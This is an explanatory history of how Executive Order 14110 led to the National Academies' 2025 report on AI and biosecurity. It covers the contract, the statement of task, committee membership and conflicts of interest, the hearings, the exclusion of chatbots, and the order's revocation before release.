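# "The Age of AI in the Life Sciences" (2025): how Executive Order 14110 led to the National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity

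## October 2023 to April 2024: the order, the contract and the statement of task

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how artificial intelligence could raise or lower biosecurity risks. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging directive on AI, on 30 October 2023. One clause required the Secretary of Defense to commission the study. The National Academies released the report on 14 March 2025, after President Donald Trump had revoked the order.

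### Biosecurity, the National Academies and AI

Biosecurity is protection against the deliberate use of biological agents, knowledge or tools to cause harm, while biosafety concerns accidents. Biosecurity drew wide attention in the United States after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2004 the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which gave the term "dual-use" a second meaning. The term had previously described technology with both civilian and military purposes. In the life sciences it came to mean anything with both a beneficial and a harmful use. Much of modern biology is dual-use in this sense, since the experiments that could make a virus spread more easily can also help researchers develop countermeasures against it.

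The National Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that advise the US government. Congress established the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and the academies of engineering and medicine followed under the same charter in 1964 and 1970. Much of their advice takes the form of consensus studies, which a federal agency often pays for. Each study has a written statement of task, which sets out what it must answer. A committee of appointed experts gathers evidence, deliberates, and agrees on findings, conclusions and recommendations. Reviewers then criticise the draft in confidence. The AI study had nine reviewers, and under the usual rules they neither endorsed the conclusions nor saw the final text. The wording of the statement of task matters a good deal because the National Academies describe the finished report as their position "on the statement of task".

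By 2023 AI had become a new concern for biosecurity specialists. Just as a chatbot learns patterns from text, a model trained on biological data learns them from DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and can then predict a molecule's structure or propose a new molecule. In 2021 researchers released AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, which predict a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that had stood for 50 years. ChatGPT followed in 2022. The National Academies attribute the renewed concern to rapid, simultaneous progress in both fields, against the background of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also note that the fear of a malicious actor recreating a known pathogen or making a new one is older than AI. It was not yet clear whether AI changed the likelihood of this happening, or by how much.

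A post by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on the order's biological provisions distinguished chatbots from biological design tools such as AlphaFold. A malicious user might gather information and plan an attack with a chatbot, while a more skilled one might use a design tool to work on the agent itself, or to alter a dangerous DNA sequence just enough that a supplier's screening software no longer recognised it. Making a weapon by either route would require laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* noted in November 2026 that someone still has to synthesise an AI-generated design and test it before anyone knows whether it does what the model predicted.

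*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 National Academies report, had already set out a framework for judging how much concern each synthetic biology capability deserves. Synthetic biology is the redesign of organisms, or their molecules, at the genetic level to give them new characteristics. The framework covered questions such as whether a technique makes it easier to create a working pathogen or worsen the harmful traits of an existing one. The same questions applied to AI-enabled biological tools, the National Academies' later name for applications built on models trained on biological data.

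### Section 4.4(a)(ii), clause by clause

The study's legal origin is section 4.4(a)(ii) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). This paragraph is in the part of the order that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

Biden gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days, until 27 February 2024, to contract with the National Academies for the study. The Secretary had to consult two White House officials, the national security adviser and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both were also to receive the finished study, along with the Secretary, the Director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the Chair of the Chief Data Officer Council, a body of the officials who manage data in federal agencies. The council's place on the list makes sense given the second of the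 four items the study had to cover, which concerned data.

- **Item A** was the risk side. The study was to assess how AI could make biosecurity risks worse and to recommend ways of reducing them. The order singled out one source of danger, generative models that have learned from biological data.
- **Item B** concerned the government's own data. The study was to consider what it means for national security when developers train generative models on datasets that the US government hosts, generates, pays for or owns, especially data on pathogens and from omics studies. The order defined omics as the biomolecules that make up a cell or cellular system, such as nucleic acids, proteins and metabolites. Here too Biden wanted recommendations for reducing the risk.
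- **Item C** was the benefit side: how AI applied to biology can reduce biosecurity risks, with recommendations on coordinating data and high-performance computing.
- **Item D** was an open slot for any other concerns and opportunities at the meeting point of AI and synthetic biology that the Secretary of Defense considered appropriate.

The US government owns, partly funds or helps to fill many biological databases, including, according to CSET, some of the largest repositories of DNA sequences and protein structures. Scientists everywhere use such databases, so a recommendation under item B to restrict them would affect far more people than the developers of AI models. CSET asked whether anyone would weigh the value of open data to research alongside the national security concerns, because item B mentions only the concerns. It also asked what framework experts would use to compare the risk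 with and without AI, which the order does not specify.

The 120-day limit applied only to the contract. Biden set no date for the report and left the parties to decide the study's timetable, so the Department of Defense could meet its only deadline before the National Academies had appointed any committee members. Other officials with tasks in the same part of the order had 180 days to produce a document.

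One of these was the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had to report to the President on AI and all four classes of threat, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models concerned. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the department finished its 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June. Axios' *DHS*, a news story from that month, said the report found that AI lowers the barrier to experiments in designing new molecules, and so raises the risk of an attack, but that some of the chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates and doubtful data. The National Academies' study, written by people outside government, overlapped with this work but covered one of the four threats in more depth.

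A second task dealt with DNA synthesis. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and until 2023 federal guidelines on screening those orders were voluntary. Section 4.4(b) of the order told the Office of Science and Technology Policy to draw up a screening framework, and told agencies that fund life-science research to require recipients to buy from compliant suppliers. The office issued the framework on 29 April 2024. CSET welcomed the measure but noted that it does not cover a lone attacker without a federal grant. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 November 2026 the White House released a national policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers.

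The order also mentions biological weapons in section 4.7, on security reviews of federal data, which ran alongside item B. Section 4.2 covers what AI developers had to report to the government. There, Biden set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training for models in general, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The White House had therefore singled out these models as a special risk before it had the study that was to assess them.

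### The contract

There is little public information about the contract. On 28 March 2024, 30 days after the deadline for the contract, the White House's *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions* reported that agencies had finished everything due by then. According to the accompanying table, the Department of Defense had "entered into a contract" with the National Academies for a study of AI, biological data and biosecurity risks. The entry gives no signing date, so the department may have met the deadline or missed it by up to 30 days. A month later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) counted the 120-day actions among those completed.

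Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tried to check such statements independently. With two other Stanford groups, it kept a public tracker of the order's requirements, with separate columns for the White House's account, the responsible agency's account, and what outsiders could verify. A requirement counted as verifiably "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. Section 4.4(a)(ii) is marked "implemented" in the White House column and "in progress" in the other two. The "in progress" rating was based on an undated page on the National Academies' website announcing that a committee was being formed, which the Stanford team first opened on 30 April 2024.

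The contract probably existed despite the rating. The National Academies were unlikely to start recruiting a committee for a study "directed by the President" without some kind of agreement, and their project page names the Department of Defense as sponsor. But the Stanford team never saw the contract, and nobody appears to have published it.

In the report's opening pages, the National Academies credit the National Academy of Sciences, the Department of Defense and the Army Research Office for support, and give a contract number, W911NF-23-D-0002. HigherGov, a commercial database of government procurement, lists that contract as "Army Board Studies" with a start date of 30 May 2023, five months before Biden signed the executive order. It is an umbrella agreement that lets the Army order studies from the National Academy of Sciences until 31 May 2028 without negotiating a new contract each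 time. The Pentagon's award notice, which Defense Daily reprinted, describes the purpose as independent expert analysis to inform Army decisions and address national security threats. The Academy recovers its costs but earns no fee, and the Army sets the funding for each study it orders.

The Army may spend up to $30 million on all the studies under the umbrella agreement together. In August 2025 it used the same agreement to set up a standing committee on global research trends, in an order that HigherGov values at up to $3.68 million. The AI study should have its own task order, with a date and an amount, but none has come to light in public contract records, so the study's cost is unknown. HigherGov's record of April 2025, a month after the report came out, shows about $6.2 million committed under the whole agreement. If that record is complete, the Army had committed no more than this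 to the AI study by then, and quite possibly much less. The National Academy of Sciences' own contribution would be additional.

Judging by the contract number, the contract the White House referred to was probably an order placed under an existing agreement. That would help explain how the department could act within a few months. It would also satisfy the executive order, which does not require a new contract.

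### From the order to the statement of task

The National Academies posted the committee's statement of task on the project page. Most of it comes directly from the order.

| Point | Executive Order 14110 | Statement of task |
|---|---|---|
| Items A to C | Risks, government data, benefits | Kept almost word for word |
| Item D | Other matters chosen by the Secretary of Defense | Absent |
| Type of threat | "Biosecurity risks", with no definition | Transmissible threats that could have epidemic- or pandemic-scale consequences |
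| Earlier work | Not mentioned | Build on the 2018 study without duplicating it |
| Form | A study submitted to five recipients | An unclassified consensus report |
| Evidence on AI | Not specified | Evidence-supported analysis of model capabilities, including trends |
| Time frame of the advice | None | Near and mid term |

Neither the Department of Defense nor the National Academies has publicly explained these differences. The only hint is in the report's acknowledgements, where the National Academies thank the department for its "support and guidance in forming the scope for the study". The department therefore helped shape the scope, but it is not known which of the changes it asked for.

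The loss of item D is the easiest to explain, because the Secretary of Defense could choose whether to add anything under it. The department may have had nothing to add, or it may just as well have regarded the new limits as its addition, but both explanations are guesses. Either way, the charge lost the only part that would have let the committee take up a question nobody had foreseen in October 2023.

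The restriction to epidemics and pandemics was a larger change. Biden's order defines many terms but not "biosecurity", and on a plain reading item A covers any deliberate misuse of biology, including toxins and pathogens that do not pass between people. The statement of task moves the focus away from these. An attack with anthrax, which was used in 2001 and does not readily spread from person to person, would fall outside that focus, however much AI had helped the attacker. There is a reasonable case for the narrower scope, since a transmissible agent can do harm on a scale that a local attack cannot and the Department of Homeland Security was already surveying the wider field, but no official source gives either reason.

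The limit was in place before the committee's first closed meeting on 14 June 2024. Stanford HAI copied it into the tracker in an entry that describes that meeting as upcoming. The committee therefore inherited the limit, and later chose to interpret it somewhat loosely.

The reference to the 2018 study meant that the committee did not have to invent a method and could not conduct a second general survey of synthetic biology. It also partly answered CSET's question about a framework, because the National Academies already knew how to use the one in the 2018 report.

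The order required the study to be delivered to five recipients and did not mention publication, so a classified study would have complied with it. Because the report was unclassified, scientists, companies and Congress could read it. This also had a drawback, particularly under item B, because the national security implications of a dataset depend partly on who is trying to exploit it, and much of what the government knows about that is secret.

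The last addition was that recommendations should suit "near- and mid-term implementation", which directed the committee towards steps that agencies could take soon. The statement of task does not define either term in years.

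## May 2024 to early 2025: the committee, its scope and the evidence it heard

At the end of April 2024 the National Academies had a sponsor and a statement of task but were still forming a committee. By the committee's first meeting on 14 June, they had recruited specialists from universities, biotechnology companies, Microsoft and the Department of Energy.

### The members

One of the committee's two co-chairs, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, had chaired the 2018 study on synthetic biology, which the new study had to build on. Two other members, Gigi Kwik Gronvall and Patrick Boyle, had also worked on that study. A quarter of the final committee therefore already knew the 2018 framework well, which saved time but made them less likely than newcomers to question it.

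Lynda Stuart, an immunologist, was executive director of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, where researchers use AI to design new proteins. Stuart had overseen early vaccine development at the Gates Foundation and spent a year at the vaccine company BioNTech. In 2024 Stuart co-wrote principles for the responsible use of AI in protein design.

| Main expertise | Members and employers |
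|---|---|
| Infectious disease and biosecurity | Michael Imperiale (University of Michigan), Gigi Kwik Gronvall (Johns Hopkins University), Jens Kuhn (Tunnell Government Services) |
| Biotechnology and biological data | Lynda Stuart (University of Washington), Patrick Boyle (Ginkgo Bioworks), Kjiersten Fagnan (Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute), Alexander Titus (Avidity Biosciences) |
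| Computer science, AI and data security | Ethan Jackson (Microsoft), Suman Jana (Columbia University), Bradley Malin (Vanderbilt University), Amarda Shehu (George Mason University) |
| Bioethics | Heidi Howard (University College Cork and Google DeepMind) |

Seven of the twelve members worked mainly at universities. Kuhn, a virologist, worked for a contractor but directed virology at a federal high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Titus had once led biotechnology planning at the Department of Defense, which sponsored the study. Judging by the official biographies, nobody on the committee was mainly an intelligence analyst.

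### Company ties and conflicts of interest

Four members had current or recent ties to companies that build large AI models, according to the biographies in the report. Jackson ran Microsoft's biosecurity platform and had been lead author of the company's response to the executive order on AI and biological threats. Malin was a consultant to Microsoft on data privacy. Howard headed evaluations of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at Google DeepMind. Gronvall had been an "expert research participant" for OpenAI from 24 March to 2 April 2024, shortly before the committee was formed. The list of members at the front of the report gives University College Cork as Howard's sole affiliation, and the Google DeepMind post appears only in the appendix.

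Such ties also matter to the sponsor because, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, a federal agency may not use a committee's advice unless the Academy followed certain rules. The Academy must publish the members' names and short biographies, allow the public to comment, and require members to declare relevant conflicts of interest. It must also make its "best efforts" to keep the committee fairly balanced and to appoint nobody with a relevant conflict, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academy promptly discloses it. The agency may not manage or control the committee.

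The National Academies first appoint committee members provisionally and give the public 20 days to comment, according to *Provide Comments on a Project*. In a 2016 account of the process, they judged balance by the whole committee's experience and perspectives, but screened each provisional member for conflicts of interest. A Microsoft employee can therefore add to a committee's balance by bringing an industry view and still have a conflict of interest.

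The National Academies must say so publicly when they appoint someone despite a conflict of interest. *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), for example, has an appendix disclosing this. The AI report has no such appendix, and the project page's only comment on the membership concerns a resignation. The National Academies therefore seem to have decided that none of the company ties was a conflict under their policy, but they have not published their reasoning. Members probably discussed the matter at the closed first meeting, since the agenda of the National Academies' *Committee on Biotechnology Capabilities for National Security Needs* (2024), which started work a month earlier, includes a discussion of bias and conflicts of interest.

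The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, argued that undisclosed conflicts had compromised the value of the National Academies' advice. It considered the revised policy of September 2021 too weak because it would still let people with potentially problematic interests serve. POGO made this criticism of the rules more than two years before the AI committee existed. The committee members' ties were public, but the National Academies have not disclosed how they judged those ties.

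Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, resigned from the committee effective 1 October 2024. The National Academies announced her resignation on the project page without giving a reason or mentioning a replacement.

### The meetings

The National Academies list 21 numbered committee meetings between 14 June 2024 and 7 March 2025. They also list three separate information-gathering meetings, but no separate public workshop. Most of the numbered meetings were hour-long closed sessions, usually on a Friday. Federal law allows a committee to deliberate in private, but generally requires it to open a meeting to the public when it gathers information from outsiders.

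The committee first met on 14 June, in a closed two-hour session. On 21 June it held a public briefing with its sponsors on the whole statement of task. Shankar Sundaram spoke for the National Security Council. The Department of Defense sent two deputy assistant secretaries: Richard C. Johnson, who dealt with nuclear policy and countering weapons of mass destruction, and Michael Horowitz, who dealt with emerging capabilities. They had 25 minutes between them, followed by half an hour of discussion.

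According to the National Academies, the sponsors wanted "a balanced understanding of both the benefits and risks". Two of the three items in the statement of task are about risks, so this request gave the benefits more weight than the task's wording alone did. The report also credits the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy with taking part, although the agenda lists no speaker from that office. The agenda, part of the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024), ends with a closed half-hour on the report's outline and topics, so the committee was planning its report more than seven weeks before it heard from any outside scientists.

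Between August and October, 21 outside experts spoke at the three information-gathering meetings. The National Academies' published agendas do not link the sessions to items in the statement of task, so the last column below matches them by subject.

| Date (2024) | Session | Speakers | Item served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August | AI and biology | John Jumper (Google DeepMind), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Yana Bromberg (Emory), Sean Ekins (Collaborations Pharmaceuticals), David Baker (Institute for Protein Design) | A and C |
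| 13 August | Generative AI tools | Kathy Wei (310 AI), Mengdi Wang (Princeton), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | A |
| 13 August | How transmissible agents cause disease | Craig Wilen (Yale), Sarah Richardson (industrial biotechnologist), Andrew Pekosz (Johns Hopkins), Pardis Sabeti (Harvard) | A |
| 14 August | Security of biological data | Bo Li (University of Chicago), Jennifer Roberts (Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health) | B |
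| 14 August | Pandemic countermeasures | Jimmy Gollihar (Houston Methodist) | C |
| 27 September | Computing and data resources | Dan Stanzione (Texas Advanced Computing Center), Kim Pruitt (National Library of Medicine) | C, partly B |
| 1 October | How transmissible agents cause disease | Arturo Casadevall (Johns Hopkins) | A |
| 1 October | Medical countermeasures | Jason McLellan (University of Texas at Austin), Emanuele Andreano (Biotecnopolo di Siena Foundation) | C |
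| 1 October | High-performance computing | Benjamin Brown (Department of Energy) | C |

The August meeting took place at the National Academies' Keck Center in Washington. Jumper and Baker, leading figures in AI for proteins, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two months later. Three of the five speakers in the opening session came from organisations where a committee member also worked: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Stuart's own institute. Some overlap was hard to avoid because so few groups led the field, but as a result the committee first heard about the tools largely from organisations that build them. Hendrycks, who spoke that afternoon, was the only one of the 21 from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

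Two of the sessions covered how pathogens cause disease and had little to do with computing. They were relevant to item A because a model can help design a more dangerous virus only if it has data on what makes viruses dangerous.

Item B, on the government's own data, received the least attention. Only the session on 14 August was mainly about the security of biological data, and it lasted one hour, out of roughly nine and a half that the committee spent in public with outside experts. Members may have discussed the subject further in private. They had seven hours of closed discussion over the two days in August, slightly more than in open session, according to the National Academies' agenda.

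The September meeting was online and lasted an hour. The National Academies said its purpose included "opportunities to coordinate both data and computing resources", which closely follows the wording of item C. Pruitt's employer, the National Library of Medicine, runs some of the federal databases covered by item B. On 1 October the committee returned to the Keck Center for a morning of talks, then met in private until the following day.

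### What the committee chose to study

According to the report's introduction, the committee chose to study AI-enabled biological tools. It limited the "biological data" behind them to publicly available data on DNA, RNA, proteins and other biomolecules, and generally left out health and medical records. A language model trained or fine-tuned on biological data was in scope even if it was built the same way as a chatbot, because scope depended on the training data. The committee excluded non-biological AI technologies that could add to biosecurity risks in ways other than helping with design.

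The statement of task focused on epidemics and pandemics, but the committee thought it "worthwhile" to look also at transmissible threats on a more limited or local scale. It also included toxins, which do not spread from person to person. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee wanted examples ranging from simple to complex. Toxins were the easiest design problem, much simpler than viruses, and gave the committee a useful point of comparison.

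The committee did not use classified information, and gave this as its reason for concentrating on the state of the science and the capabilities of the models rather than attempting a threat assessment. A threat assessment would have had to consider who might want to carry out an attack and what skills and materials they had, and much of the evidence on that is secret. The 2018 framework does cover such matters, through four factors: how usable a technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the people involved would need, and how far others could limit the harm. The report is slightly inconsistent about the framework's role. According to the introduction, the study used it, while the summary describes the committee's work as a technical assessment that can be combined with the framework for a full account of the risk.

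The government planned to do some of the classified work outside the committee. On 24 October 2024 the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It directed the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI models, to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations of whether advanced models could create or worsen chemical and biological threats.

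### The argument over chatbots

The committee's most contentious decision was to leave out general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It gave little explanation. It said its charge concerned how tools trained on biological data could affect the design of transmissible agents, and chatbots do not fit that description.

The statement of task can also be read more broadly. Item A covers how "artificial intelligence" can increase biosecurity risks, "including" risks from generative AI trained on biological data, which suggests that biological models were only one example. But on the project page the National Academies describe the study as being about "AI-enabled biological design tools" and training data, and they use similar language in their notices for the closed meetings. The narrow reading may therefore have come from the National Academies as well as the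 committee.

There was a reasonable case for the exclusion in 2024. *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, an Axios news story from August 2024, reported that experts from OpenAI, the research institute RAND and elsewhere thought the language models of the time did not increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, partly because there was too little data to train them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion because it sold language models, which RAND did not. The biosecurity experts in the same story called for new rules on advanced models applied to biology, the kind of model the committee was studying.

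Other parts of the government were also better placed to test chatbots. The October memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. The memorandum came out after the last hearing, so it cannot explain the committee's original choice to leave chatbots out of its study, but it did make the omission less serious.

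The main argument against excluding chatbots is that it set aside much of the question of whether AI could help amateurs cause harm, since design tools, as CSET had noted, suit more skilled users. In The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech*, published after the report, Titus nevertheless called the idea that AI will enable amateurs to develop sophisticated biological threats "highly speculative". That may have been a fair judgement of the design tools, but the committee had not studied the kind of AI that an amateur would be most likely to use.

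A related objection is that much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in the laboratory work, which the committee concluded design tools do not necessarily make easier. A general-purpose assistant might make it easier by explaining a method or suggesting why an experiment failed, and a study of design tools alone would miss that effect.

The boundary between general-purpose language models and specialised biology tools was also likely to blur. In a background paper for the committee, Brian Hie of Stanford University described combining the two as a "promising frontier", though still at an early stage. A user might then operate a difficult design tool through a chatbot. The committee recognised this and included in its scope future uses of general-purpose models as interfaces or assistants for biological tools.

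The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, took a wider view from the start. Its study of AI and biological risk (CNAS, 2024), published on the day the August hearings began, set out to consider the "diverse ways" in which AI could alter existing risks and the technical capabilities that would matter most.

Howard tested language models for these very risks and Gronvall had just done work for OpenAI, so a lack of expertise does not explain the exclusion. The exclusion meant that neither had to judge the chatbots of a company with which they had ties. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but the National Academies could have avoided the question by explaining the decision more fully. The exclusion was a sensible division of labour with the government's own testers. It is harder to defend as a reading of item A, because the committee had been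 asked about AI in general and answered for only one kind.

### Hie's paper and the outside review

*Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), an appendix to the report, surveys the main types of model and the data behind them. Hie alone is responsible for its content. To train a typical protein model, developers hide some of the amino acids in a large collection of protein sequences and have the model predict them. The model learns which positions tend to change together during evolution, often because they are close together in the folded protein, and which mutations a protein can tolerate.

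Designers then combine several models. A generative model proposes new proteins, a predictive model scores them, and researchers make and test the most promising ones in a laboratory. They can use the results to improve the models for the next round.

The survey includes four models for viral proteins, one of which Hie and colleagues published in 2021. Three estimate how well a mutated protein would escape the immune system, and the fourth estimates how well a variant would spread. Vaccine developers can use such predictions to prepare for new variants, but they could also interest someone trying to make a virus harder to treat. Hie's abstract does not mention biosecurity, so the committee had to judge the risk itself.

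Hie also showed that the data were uneven. Researchers have spent decades collecting protein structures in one public database, the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold depended on it. No comparable database exists for large-scale measurements of how mutations change what a protein does. Those results are often scattered through the supplementary files of individual papers. The committee later made data availability central to its advice on what governments should watch.

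After 8 November 2024 the committee met only three more times, in December, January and March. Outside review may have taken place in the gaps between these meetings, but the National Academies have not published its dates. The nine reviewers were Leyma De Haro (Merrick & Company), Sara Del Valle (Los Alamos National Laboratory), Drew Endy (Stanford), Casey Greene (University of Colorado), Andy Kilianski (Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health), Filippa Lentzos (King's College London), Greg McKelvey (RAND), Dawn Meyerriecks (MITRE) and Russell Schwartz (Carnegie Mellon). None was listed as working for an AI company. Meyerriecks sat on the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, one of the three National Academies boards named on the report's title page.

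Jeffrey Skolnick of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Fred Schneider of Cornell University oversaw the review. Their job was to make sure it was independent and that the committee considered every comment carefully. Because the review was confidential, it is not known whether any reviewer objected to leaving out chatbots.

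## January to May 2025: the order revoked and the report released

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The committee had finished its public hearings but still had at least one meeting left.

| Date (2025) | Event | Days after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Executive Order 14148 revokes Executive Order 14110 | 0 |
| 23 January | Executive Order 14179 starts a review of actions taken under the old order | 3 |
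| 7 March | The committee holds its last meeting | 46 |
| 13 March | First briefing for Congress | 52 |
| 14 March | The National Academies release the report | 53 |
| 17 March | Trump formally reports the revocation to the House of Representatives | 56 |
| 18 April | Second briefing for Congress | 88 |
| 9 May | Third briefing for Congress | 109 |

The report came out about sixteen and a half months (501 days) after President Biden signed the order. The committee worked for exactly nine months, from its first meeting to publication.

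### The two Trump orders

In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 78 of the previous administration's executive actions, on subjects from climate policy to the order of succession in the Treasury. Executive Order 14110 is fifty-ninth on the list. Trump gave no reason specific to AI, but criticized Biden's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in general. He directed the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything the government had done under the 78 actions, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

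The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required a second review, which dealt only with AI. Trump told three White House officials, including the national security adviser, to immediately review all policies, regulations and "other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order, and to identify any that conflicted with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, or propose doing so.

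Neither order mentions the study, the National Academies or biosecurity. On a broad reading, however, hiring the National Academies was an action taken under the old order, so either review could have covered it. The study would have been an unlikely target because it regulated nobody and part of its task was to find useful applications of AI. In the second order, Trump singled out only two documents for revision, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

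### Why the study continued

Biden's executive order instructed the Department of Defense to commission the study. According to the White House, the department had done so almost ten months before Trump revoked the order.

The contract was separate from the order. It is an agreement between the government and the National Academy of Sciences that lasts until the work is complete or one side ends it under its terms. Federal contracts normally let the government stop work early for its own convenience, but an official has to give the contractor written notice. Trump's orders did not include such notice, and there is no sign that the Department of Defense gave any. The Army's umbrella agreement also predated Biden's order.

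The wording of Trump's orders supports this reading. They called for a review of actions taken under the revoked order, which would have been unnecessary if revocation had automatically cancelled those actions.

The revocation ended the requirement to submit the finished study to five named recipients. After that, only the contract determined who had to receive the report. The Department of Defense was presumably entitled to a copy as the customer, but whether anyone else was is unknown without the contract's text.

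Congress received formal notice of the revocation three days after the report came out, in a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. The letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), had no bearing on the study. In it, Trump cited the laws on national emergencies. Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks, and Trump confirmed that this emergency remained in effect.

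### Whether the revocation affected the timing

The National Academies released the report 53 days after Biden's order was revoked. The order set no delivery date, and the project page gives no planned release date, so neither can be used to tell whether the revocation delayed the report.

The report's footnotes record when the authors consulted each web page. Most of the dates are in October and November 2024, but the notes for two definitions in the summary are dated 30 December, and several in the chapter on data are dated 2 to 8 January 2025. Most of these January notes belong to a single passage, on how the National Institutes of Health controls access to genetic data. A peer reviewer may have asked for more detail there, though this is a guess. In any case, the National Academies were still working on the text less than two weeks before Trump took office.

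That left 65 days for any remaining review, the committee's last meeting, editing and production, which is not long for a report of this kind. Neither the press release nor the report's opening pages explain the timing. An ordinary schedule would account for it and is a simpler explanation than a political delay, though the footnotes would not show a short pause while staff waited to see whether the department would cancel the work.

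### The order in the published text

The report still presents Executive Order 14110 as its mandate. In the preface, the co-chairs write that the Department of Defense commissioned the study "as directed in Executive Order", which is historically accurate because Biden's order was the reason for the study. The National Academies published this statement without noting that the order was no longer in force.

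Other passages, in the chapter on protecting innovation, are harder to defend. The National Academies open the chapter with the order's first two principles, as if they were current policy. They describe its provisions on DNA synthesis in the present tense and note that their recommendations resemble initiatives in the order and in Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024. A reader in March 2025 would not have learned from the chapter that Trump had revoked the order, or that his officials were reviewing what agencies had done under it.

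Somebody almost certainly changed a link in the report after the inauguration. The introduction says the National Academies consulted the memorandum on 3 November 2024, when the live White House website was still Biden's, but the link leads to the archived copy of his site. The chapter on protecting innovation still gives the old White House address for the DNA screening framework, so the links were not updated consistently. Whoever updated the link knew that the administration had changed and could easily have added a sentence about the revocation. The National Academies may have considered it too late to alter text that had passed peer review, but they have not said so.

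The press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), names the Department of Defense as sponsor but mentions neither the order nor its revocation. Its headline puts the benefits of AI before the need for monitoring, which suited an administration that wanted to promote the technology. This emphasis may not have been a response to the new government, though, since Biden's officials had also asked the committee to give the benefits due weight.

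### Congress and the five recipients

The National Academies briefed Congress by Zoom on 13 March, the day before they released the report to the public, and held two more briefings five and eight weeks after the release. All three were only for members of Congress and their staff. Biden had not included Congress among the study's recipients, but it was a useful audience after the revocation because several recommendations call for federal spending, which Congress controls.

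The National Academies' web pages on the study do not record a formal submission to any of the five officials on Biden's list. The officials were in very different positions by then.

The Secretary of Defense headed the department that had paid for the work. The posts of national security adviser and Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy also still existed. An early 2025 list by the health policy organisation KFF has Mike Waltz as national security adviser and Michael Kratsios as the nominee for director. A later version lists Marco Rubio as national security adviser and Kratsios as director. Waltz's successor would therefore soon have needed any copy sent to Waltz in March.

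The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy was the recipient whose work was closest to the report's subject, but it was barely functioning. Congress created the office in 2022 but never appropriated money for it, according to KVIA, a Texas television station, so it relied on staff lent and paid by other organisations. Political Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025), quoting Time magazine, reported that more than half of the office's 18 staff would be gone by Inauguration Day. The last remaining staff had left by the end of June, according to Think Global Health, a health policy website. When the report came out in mid-March, the office could have had no more than a handful of people.

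Accounts differ on whether the pandemic office had a director. CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported that Trump had chosen Parker, a veterinarian and former senior health official. KFF listed him in the post, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, said he had been appointed to it. Think Global Health, however, reports that the appointment never came about and that Parker instead became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council. This account is the most convincing because it names the post he actually held and explains how the confusion arose.

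Under either title, Parker was the White House official most likely to use the study. He worked with a small, shrinking team left over from the Biden administration and resigned in July 2025, four months after the release. The pandemic office has since recovered only slightly. It had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*.

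The Chief Data Officer Council, which has the least to do with biosecurity, was disrupted least by the change of government. *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (Young, 2025) renewed it on 15 January, five days before Biden left office. The council was still operating under Trump and updated its charter in September 2025.

### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Safety Institute

The report also relies on the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden issued in October 2024. The report's introduction has a table of nine tasks from the memorandum that concern biology, and the US AI Safety Institute is among the bodies responsible for five of them. The memorandum also made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. This helps explain why the committee addressed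 one recommendation, on watching for worrying datasets and capabilities, jointly to the institute and the Department of Defense.

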